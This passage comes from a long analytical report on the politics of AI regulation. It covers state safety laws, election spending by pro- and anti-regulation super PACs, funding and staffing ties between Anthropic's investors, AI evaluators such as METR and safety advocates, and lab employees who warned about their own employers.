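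The demands hurt small groups even though they yielded no documents. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not find an insurer willing to cover the Midas Project, and at least one told him the OpenAI dispute was the reason. Many nonprofit leaders whom Zeff contacted that month would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

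Kwon's argument was about the group's motives, and OpenAI backed it with a subpoena. Within one week, OpenAI asked whether Musk was behind a group that had campaigned for SB 53, and Sacks blamed such laws on Anthropic, Musk's rival. Neither Kwon nor Sacks produced evidence of a payment or an instruction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community was very critical of xAI.

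### The RAISE Act (New York, 2025)

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator. Their version was stricter than SB 53. It required safety plans and prompt incident reports, and it prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most powerful models, with fines of up to $30 million for a repeat violation. Hinton and Bengio supported it.

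Anthropic did not back this version. That June, its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Bores disagreed, saying he had written it to exclude small companies. Critics who treat Anthropic as the sponsor of every state AI law tend to overlook this exchange. Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after Bores and Gounardes agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold, sets much smaller fines than the original bill and no longer prohibits the release of risky models. It takes effect in January 2027. After these changes, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act and also asked for a federal law. This was the widest agreement so far between the two companies and the advocates,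 and it came only after the advocates had lost the most demanding part of the bill.

### Attempts to bar states from regulating AI

Instead of fighting each state's bill, the largest companies can try to get Congress to forbid such laws, which is called federal pre-emption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House that March for relief from differing state rules, and Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and many other groups opposed it, as did many state attorneys general from both parties.

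Amodei joined them, calling the ban "too blunt" and urging the White House to drop it, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* (2025). The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt in Congress failed that autumn. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't cancel a state law by itself.

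OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want national rules, so their disagreement is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI wants those rules to replace state laws, and Anthropic has been willing to let states act while Congress does nothing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that a single federal approach would be better than a "patchwork" of state laws. A single approach would be simpler to follow, but if Congress bars state laws and never passes its own, the companies will have no rules to follow. Advocates mainly objected to that risk.

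### Election money

Both sides then put money into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single, light national framework for regulating AI. Its largest named donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and ran advertisements about the economy or immigration that often did not mention AI. It works through Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its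 donors.

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". Obsolete collected reasons to doubt how separate the two are. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Lehane was involved in the early conversations that led to the group, and WIRED that he helped to set it up. In June, the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied being one. A policy strategist in Washington said that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. There is good evidence that Lehane helped at the start, but the only evidence that OpenAI itself paid is the text message.

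Public First, on the other side, supports stricter oversight. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and several super PACs. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the nonprofit in February 2026, and many newspapers wrongly reported that the company was paying for campaign advertisements. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic said so only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the ambiguity had probably helped Public First, because politicians believed it had a rich company behind its campaign spending.

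By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which drew on federal records. That implies Anthropic gave about $20 million more after its first gift, and Transformer's report covered only the first. Even if the restriction applied to all of Anthropic's gifts, money for "educating the public" can pay for an advertisement that praises a congressman's work on AI safeguards and tells viewers to call him.

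| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | One national framework with light rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Largest known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; many other donors are not public |
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025 by its own count; $50.3 million in its main committee's filing | $80 million by September 2026 |
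| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million by its own count |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and the number of winners come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. Official filings show less spending. The Intercept analysed them in late October and found that the two networks together had spent $50.7 million on the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Of the primary spending, $27.38 million came from Leading the Future, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, so Public First would have spent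 roughly $23 million. The rest of Public First's $63 million was probably issue advertising by its nonprofit, which the filings would not count as direct campaign spending.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was Leading the Future's first major target. He lost his Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. His supporters at Public First had outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so money alone can't explain his defeat, although critics of the industry often say it does. Al Olszewski had a better reason to complain. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that he lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

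Leading the Future lost support from some donors because of the Bores race. Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. The group's number of winning candidates overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In South Carolina, a safe Republican state, two committees spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate who lost. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor, who then endorsed state AI laws that its donors oppose.

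Public First had fewer winners, but two of them had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's, will both enter the House of Representatives. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, noted that both networks had largely withdrawn from general elections, where anger about data centres helped Democrats who campaigned against the technology companies. Voters who were angry about electricity bills were not voting on extinction risk, so their votes don't show that Public First or people who warn about superintelligence had persuaded them.

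Anthropic's money is the best evidence in this section for treating the two groups as one camp. Anthropic paid for half the budget of Public First, the main pro-regulation group, and the two agreed about which laws they wanted. NDTV Profit called Amodei one of the group's funders, alongside "other AI safety advocates", which puts a chief executive in the same category as people who campaign against his industry. But Public First does not represent every advocate. It supports moderate rules of the kind Anthropic accepts, and its victories do nothing for a protester who wants Anthropic to stop training models. The industry did not have a single plan either, since OpenAI's president, Brockman, funded Leading the Future's efforts to defeat candidates whom Anthropic's money helped to support.

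### The reported fake doomer accounts

Build American AI also hired people to argue online. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's AI as a threat. She knew because an agency had offered her money. That month Johnston found that the nonprofit was paying a contractor whose AI-generated "journalists" attacked critics of the industry. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

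In June, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the nonprofit Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. One, "Doomers are dumb", started in July 2025, ten days after the nonprofit filed its incorporation papers in Nevada, and at first posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public, the account switched to posting about AI and began arguing with the other, "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day.

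If the link is real, people paid to promote AI invented a frightening advocate. According to Obsolete, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Altman's property. People associated with the super PAC later blamed such attacks on violent language from AI's opponents. The account also claimed to have mailed dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres.

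Johnston has reason to dislike the AI industry's tactics after OpenAI's subpoena, and timing alone would prove little, since many accounts began posting about AI in the autumn of 2025. Nothing in the report shows that Brockman, Andreessen or anyone at OpenAI knew about the accounts, and a contractor could have created them without instructions. But a reader who has seen only the worst posts from "doomers" should be less sure that doomers wrote them.

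### Audits and national rules

SB 53 left open who should check what the labs report about themselves, a question that two California bills from 2025 addressed. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Its original version would also have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

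SB 813 most closely resembles the regulatory capture critics fear, of the examples here, because companies that could afford certification would have gained protection from lawsuits. But certification was voluntary, so the bill would not have kept start-ups out of the market. It also differed greatly from SB 1047, whose sponsors wanted developers to face more legal risk.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 that regulation belonged in Washington, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. Advocates care whether the national rules would be as strict as the state laws they replaced. The call also puts OpenAI in an awkward position with Leading the Future, which its president helped to finance. The group says it wants a national framework too, but its spokesman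 has reminded supporters of regulation that no bill can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and lawmakers the group has helped to elect can help block one.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other labs and investors | Advocacy groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047: safety plans, ability to shut models down, liability for disasters | Opposed | Asked for weaker terms, then gave hesitant approval | Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Musk in favour | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode sponsored it | Vetoed in 2024 |
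| SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports | Asked for exemptions; denies opposing it | Endorsed | Andreessen Horowitz critical; Meta approved after signing | Encode sponsored it | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act: safety plans and incident reports | Supported the final version | Called the first version too broad; supported the final one | Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Hinton and Bengio supported the first version | Law, in force from January 2027 |
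| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Wanted relief from state rules | Opposed | Google wanted relief from state rules; Andreessen Horowitz backed the ban | Encode and the Future of Life Institute opposed | Senate removed it in 2025 |

Companies and advocates agreed most often on disclosure. They disagreed about liability and about stopping risky releases, and advocates gave up much of what they wanted on both issues so that a law could pass. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether states could act before Congress did. Pause activists wanted to halt the training of more capable models, but none of these measures would have done so, and no legislator in this record had put such a halt to a vote.

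## Money, staff and ideas the two groups share

Labs and advocates have fought over several AI bills, but critics such as Sacks can accept that and still distrust both. The strongest case for treating them as one camp rests on shared funders and personal ties. A few rich people invested in Anthropic and also pay for much of the work on AI safety. When Anthropic's shares rise, these donors have more to give away, so the groups that warn about AI can grow, and their warnings make a careful lab look necessary. The people who run the nonprofits, the foundations and the labs have also worked for one another, and some are friends or relatives. People with these ties can go easy on one another without lying, taking orders or following a secret plan.

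Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made this argument in a post on X two days after Amodei called for pacing in September (Bass, 2026). He named the arrangement the "Anthropic Network" and asked Congress to investigate it. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post soon had nearly 5 million views, but said it had not checked whether he was right. Most of his claims concern grants, shareholdings and jobs, many of which leave public records.

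### Investors who also fund safety groups

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest example of a person with a role in both groups. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Wilcox and Anthropic's own announcement at the time. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants of tens of millions of dollars a year, largely to groups that work on extinction risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support.

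However, Tallinn has also backed and funded efforts that conflict with his financial interest in Anthropic. He signed the 2023 pause letter, which applied to Anthropic as well as its rivals. When MIRI, which wants Anthropic to give up its main project, asked the public for $6 million in December 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. Tallinn has said that he invests in labs partly so that he can argue for safety inside them. Whether or not that is true, he would not fund MIRI if he only wanted to protect his Anthropic shares.

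Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy distributes. The grant-making organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, cites a 2023 estimate that puts its spending on AI safety research at $336 million.

Moskovitz also took part in Anthropic's 2021 round. Protos relayed a Forbes report that the couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation and about $12 billion at the offer price in November.

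Moskovitz replied to Bass, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Bass claims the shares make up most of the portfolio of the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, but no public document confirms this. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and lists private holdings under general headings that don't mention Anthropic.

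The argument over which legal entity holds the shares matters less than it seems. If a charity holds them, Moskovitz can't spend the gains on himself, but the charity can still give more when Anthropic does well. Its staff may care about having more to give even if he does not. Now that the shares trade publicly, the charity could make its giving depend less on Anthropic by selling them and buying something else.

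Critics have mostly overlooked a third investor, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who also took part in the 2021 round. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that he and his wife set up, among its donors. This link between an early Anthropic investor and METR is better documented than the one Bass alleges, but it doesn't fit his story well because Schmidt does not belong to effective altruism, which Bass and Wilcox treat as the network's shared creed. Wilcox's other example from that movement, Sam Bankman-Fried, led a larger round in 2022 through his cryptocurrency companies, but their bankruptcy estate has since sold the shares.

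### What Anthropic's staff have promised to give

Bass focused on money that investors had already given, but staff may give far more. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts. At the offer price, the founders' 80% comes to nearly $120 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving had distributed just over $4 billion in total when it changed its name.

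No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. The founders may prefer to give to medicine or global poverty relief, and employees generally can't sell shares in the first months after a listing. But if even a twentieth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would exceed Coefficient's total spending to date on all causes. Safety groups that accepted it would then depend on people who made their fortunes at the company those groups most need to judge, and critics who say Anthropic controls the safety movement would have a much stronger case in 2030 than in 2026.

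METR seems to have anticipated this. In an undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder Beth Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Under this stricter rule, METR cannot accept money from what could become the largest source of funding in its field.

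### Karnofsky and the traffic between nonprofits and labs

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an October 2026 opinion article, uses these ties as its main evidence that Anthropic's preferred evaluators are not independent. However, Karnofsky no longer works for Open Philanthropy, and he spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, before he joined Anthropic.

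The ties go back further than most critics mention. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its description of the grant that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. So Hot Air has some basis for mentioning Dario Amodei's "roommate", although a later part of the same post is gossip about the sex lives of effective altruists.

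Christiano connects more of these organisations than Karnofsky does. He left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where Barnes built the team that became METR in 2023 (Infobae, *Quién está detrás de METR*, 2026). He was also one of the first trustees of the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board, and left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. For part of 2023, he therefore helped oversee one of the labs tested by evaluators from the organisation he had founded. Bad results would have been awkward for him even without a financial interest in Anthropic.

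Many less prominent people have made similar moves. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on extinction risk for Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra went from Open Philanthropy to METR. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Infobae reports that METR employs former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

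The two groups share staff partly because very few people can evaluate frontier AI models. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with the labs' pay to hire researchers who might otherwise join them. Business Standard reported that she was still struggling to find enough researchers after raising a great deal of money. Nuclear regulators also hire engineers mostly from the industry they regulate. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic one day, or who used to share an office with the people she assesses, has a reason to soften her criticism.

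The labs have recently hired outside critics as well. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a former White House adviser, Dean Ball, who went to OpenAI. He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a professor in such fields. Hashim worries that the labs will absorb anyone able to criticise them well. If so, a larger share of the remaining outside critics will be people the labs never wanted to hire, and they may be easier to dismiss.

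### Who pays the evaluators

METR, an AI evaluator, raised $71 million in new commitments in six months of 2026, according to Protos. Bass wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". That is false if it means Anthropic pays METR, which says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR does accept access to their models and large amounts of free use that would otherwise cost it a lot of money. Barnes herself gave free access as an example of a conflicting incentive.

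The American Conservative makes the milder claim that Open Philanthropy funds METR in part. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It does include TED's funding initiative, the Audacious Project, along with the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. But it also includes pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, which effective altruists founded, and ends with "many others", so Moskovitz's money could have reached METR indirectly. METR doesn't disclose how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't work out how much of its budget depends on people who own Anthropic shares. Publishing the amounts could settle much of the argument.

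Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, including METR, that had published a letter asking labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found the same people on several boards and in several jobs. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and a Georgetown research centre that effective altruists fund. Bak-Coleman exempts a few groups from his criticism, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He made his diagram of these connections with substantial help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes, so any individual connection it shows needs checking.

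Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' shareholders funded the charities that paid for inspections of oil companies, and whether a nonprofit in between would reassure them. He does not accuse anyone of taking orders. He also quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest test, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in its assessment if METR published the details of the conflict. I think many reasonable people would trust METR's assessment of Anthropic somewhat less if they learned that two of Anthropic's earliest investors had donated to METR, but they would probably still trust it more than Anthropic's assessment of itself.

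Access may influence METR more than donations do. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received Anthropic hardware, office space and use of its internal tools. METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, which helps its independence a lot. But Protos had described the agreement announced in September as lasting eight weeks. If METR needs Anthropic's consent to return after that, it has a reason to be tactful, whoever funds it.

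Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The rule covers the evaluators' own holdings, so it would not exclude an evaluator whose donor holds a stake worth billions.

#### Accenture

Accenture, a consulting company, has the most direct financial conflict of any evaluator Anthropic has announced, and it has little to do with effective altruism. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion to build capacity for this kind of work, and it does not state a fee.

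Anthropic is, however, paying Accenture directly for now, while nonprofits such as METR would run their trials with their own resources, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic says it would rather have governments or a pooled fund pay in the long run. Accenture was already Anthropic's customer and partner. The two had agreed in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement of the evaluation deal. If its evaluators found something alarming in Claude, Accenture would have to explain it to clients who had bought Claude on its advice.

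#### Other evaluators

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in older industries. Company auditors are paid this way and are useful, though they sometimes fail badly. Epoch AI, the research institute that measures AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. OpenAI, the lab furthest from the network that Bass describes, paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had contributed without knowing about it, and Epoch later said it should have been more open.

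### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A different conflict of interest involved Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. In July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors, so the law he was promoting might have brought new customers to a company like Gray Swan. Ng was almost certainly referring to Hendrycks when he wrote that a backer of SB 1047 had a conflict of interest.

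Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares to show that he was not in it for the money, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. He did have a conflict of interest until then, and he should have dealt with it before a journalist wrote about it. But if the critics' suspicion was right, he would have been expected to protect his stake, and he gave it up.

Gray Swan would also have been an odd way for labs and advocates to plot together, since another of its co-founders, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, the same month that OpenAI came out against the bill. Hendrycks has a clearer link to a lab as a safety adviser to Musk's xAI. He takes a salary of one dollar and no shares, but the post means he doesn't fully fit the definition of an independent advocate, and readers should know about it when he criticises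 xAI's rivals.

### Who funds whom

The table lists the links critics cite most often. "Documented" means that one of the parties has confirmed the link or that it appears in an official record.

| From | To | What the link is | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | Led the $124 million round in 2021 | Documented |
| Jaan Tallinn | METR, MIRI and others | Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Documented |
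| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | Shares that a charity now holds | Documented; Forbes estimated the size |
| Eric Schmidt | Anthropic and METR | Took part in the 2021 round; his foundation gives to METR | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $3.7 million in two awards | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving | METR | Direct or indirect grants | Disputed; METR's published list does not name it |
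| Anthropic | METR | Payment for evaluations | False |
| Anthropic and other labs | METR | Free use of models | Documented |
| Anthropic's employees | METR | Personal donations | Formerly allowed within limits; now forbidden |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Payment for evaluation | Documented |
| Anthropic | Accenture | A $1 billion fee | False; this is what each side expects to invest |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | About $40 million | Documented |
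| Anthropic | MIRI, PauseAI and other groups that want a halt | Any funding | No evidence |

### What a shared donor can do

The Tarbell Center trains and pays reporters who cover AI. Wilcox notes that it has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. According to Protos, Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its money as of 2025, but says that donors have no say in what its reporters write. Bass says that Tarbell promotes alarm about AI for Anthropic's benefit.

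Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter for which Hashim wrote about the labs' hiring. Transformer revealed the restriction on Anthropic's gift to Public First, which was awkward for both organizations. That story is evidence against the idea that Moskovitz's money is meant to buy Anthropic good coverage, though it doesn't prove that Tarbell is impartial. Tarbell's reporters may still be too ready to believe that AI is dangerous, but that bias can hurt Anthropic when they cover its models.

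If donors controlled these groups, there would be evidence of it, such as a report that a donor suppressed, a demand that a group dropped after a phone call, or a grant that ended after a group criticized Anthropic. Bass, Wilcox and The American Conservative give no such examples. They show that money could have given somebody influence, which is a good reason to look for such evidence but not a substitute for it.

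Donors influence a field mainly by choosing to support groups that already share their views. Coefficient Giving has funded a lot of technical research and policy work but very little protest, so groups that favour moderate rules have offices and paid staff, while groups that want a halt rely mostly on volunteers. This should worry critics of Anthropic because it shifts the whole debate toward proposals that labs can accept. Pause activists have complained about it for years, and critics who call them part of the network seldom notice that this pattern of funding puts them at a disadvantage.

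Hot Air says that Anthropic is "the creature of a movement" and that Amodei formed a movement around himself. The dates support only the first claim. Years before Anthropic existed, Tallinn was funding work on AI risk with money from Skype, and Open Philanthropy had begun its AI programme with money from Facebook. Anthropic grew out of a movement that already had donors and institutes. It has since become by far the richest organisation the movement has produced, and donations pledged by its staff could make the movement dependent on Anthropic, but that had not happened when Hot Air made its claim.

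The ties also vary widely among advocates. MIRI has taken money from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though it is far older than Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin. Yoshua Bengio has closer ties to the network than he did in 2023, because his research nonprofit LawZero launched in 2025 with support from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. He had already signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the grants can't explain why.

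Geoffrey Hinton has no such institute to fund. Bass, Wilcox and The American Conservative name no grant to PauseAI, Stop AI or Stop the AI Race, and groups that small can survive without foundation money. Organisations that campaign on present harms are even further removed from this funding. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, began with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, and spends much of its time criticising effective altruists. A complaint about Anthropic investors' money applies strongly to METR and Tarbell, weakly to MIRI and, on the evidence so far, not at all to the people who marched on Anthropic's offices in September.

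### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think beliefs unite the two groups more than money does. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres used the name "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements look forward to technology that will transform human beings or replace them with something better. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on people in the distant future should weigh very heavily in our decisions.

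Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share founders, donors and members, and they trace the movements' ideals to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, partly through Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". According to them, believers founded and funded AGI companies because they see AGI as the way to reach utopia. Fear of extinction belongs to the same set of beliefs, because believers expect extinction if the project goes wrong. In this account, people who predict paradise and people who predict catastrophe agree about how powerful AI will be and disagree only about whether anyone can control it. Gebru and Torres object that nobody can test a machine meant to do everything the way an engineer tests one with a definite purpose, and they want developers to build narrow systems instead.

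The thesis describes the labs' origins quite well. Legg, Altman and Musk took these ideas seriously before they co-founded their labs. When WIRED asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she didn't identify with the term. That is hard to take at face value because her husband co-founded two of the movement's main institutions.

The TESCREAL critique is much weaker as an argument about whether to believe the warnings. Many people, including most statisticians, have eugenicists among their intellectual forebears but use ideas that don't depend on eugenics. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk that the label lumps together people who disagree about most things. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after long careers in ordinary computer science and would be hard to place in the bundle. Arms manufacturers and disarmament campaigners also agree that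 nuclear weapons are powerful, but that agreement doesn't make the campaigners part of the arms trade.

Müller and Spielkamp make a narrower version of the argument. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but think that optimists and pessimists both treat AGI as inevitable, which leads the public to debate how to control it instead of whether to build it. They also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. This is a good criticism of a lab that funds safety research while it continues building.

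The charge of inevitability fails against activists who want to stop AGI from being built. One of the paper's examples of pessimistic inevitability is Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, whose title includes a call to shut it all down, and no one would call for that if he thought AGI was bound to arrive anyway. The paper also mentions that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the foundation could get people into useful offices, but not that the fellow changed what Heinrich did, and the Senate never passed the comprehensive law that the four were working toward.

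Gebru and Torres call for abandoning the attempt to build AGI, which the labs would strongly oppose. On that question they are much closer to PauseAI than to Amodei, although they think PauseAI's main reason for wanting to stop AGI development is a fantasy.

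## Lab employees who warn against their own employers

Employees who criticise their own lab are hard to classify as either company executives or independent advocates. Since they can lose money by speaking out, people who judge warnings by motive should trust them more than they trust a chief executive. Yet critics have described the best known of them, Jacob Coxon, as a tool of Anthropic, a tool of Anthropic's opponents, or both.

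### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 and left in April 2024, saying he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the contract existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

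The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI soon dropped the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares, though he had every reason to expect to lose them when he refused to sign.

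OpenAI's contract is weak evidence against the claim that AI companies promote fear of AI as hype. A company that profits from frightening stories about AI has no need to silence the people likely to tell them. But the clause covered every kind of criticism, and OpenAI's lawyers may not have been thinking about safety at all.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

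- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees had earned;
- to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Its signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which is nearly the opposite of Marc Andreessen's charge that the companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. OpenAI's opposition two months later to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, fits the signatories' description better than his.

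### The July 2026 letter

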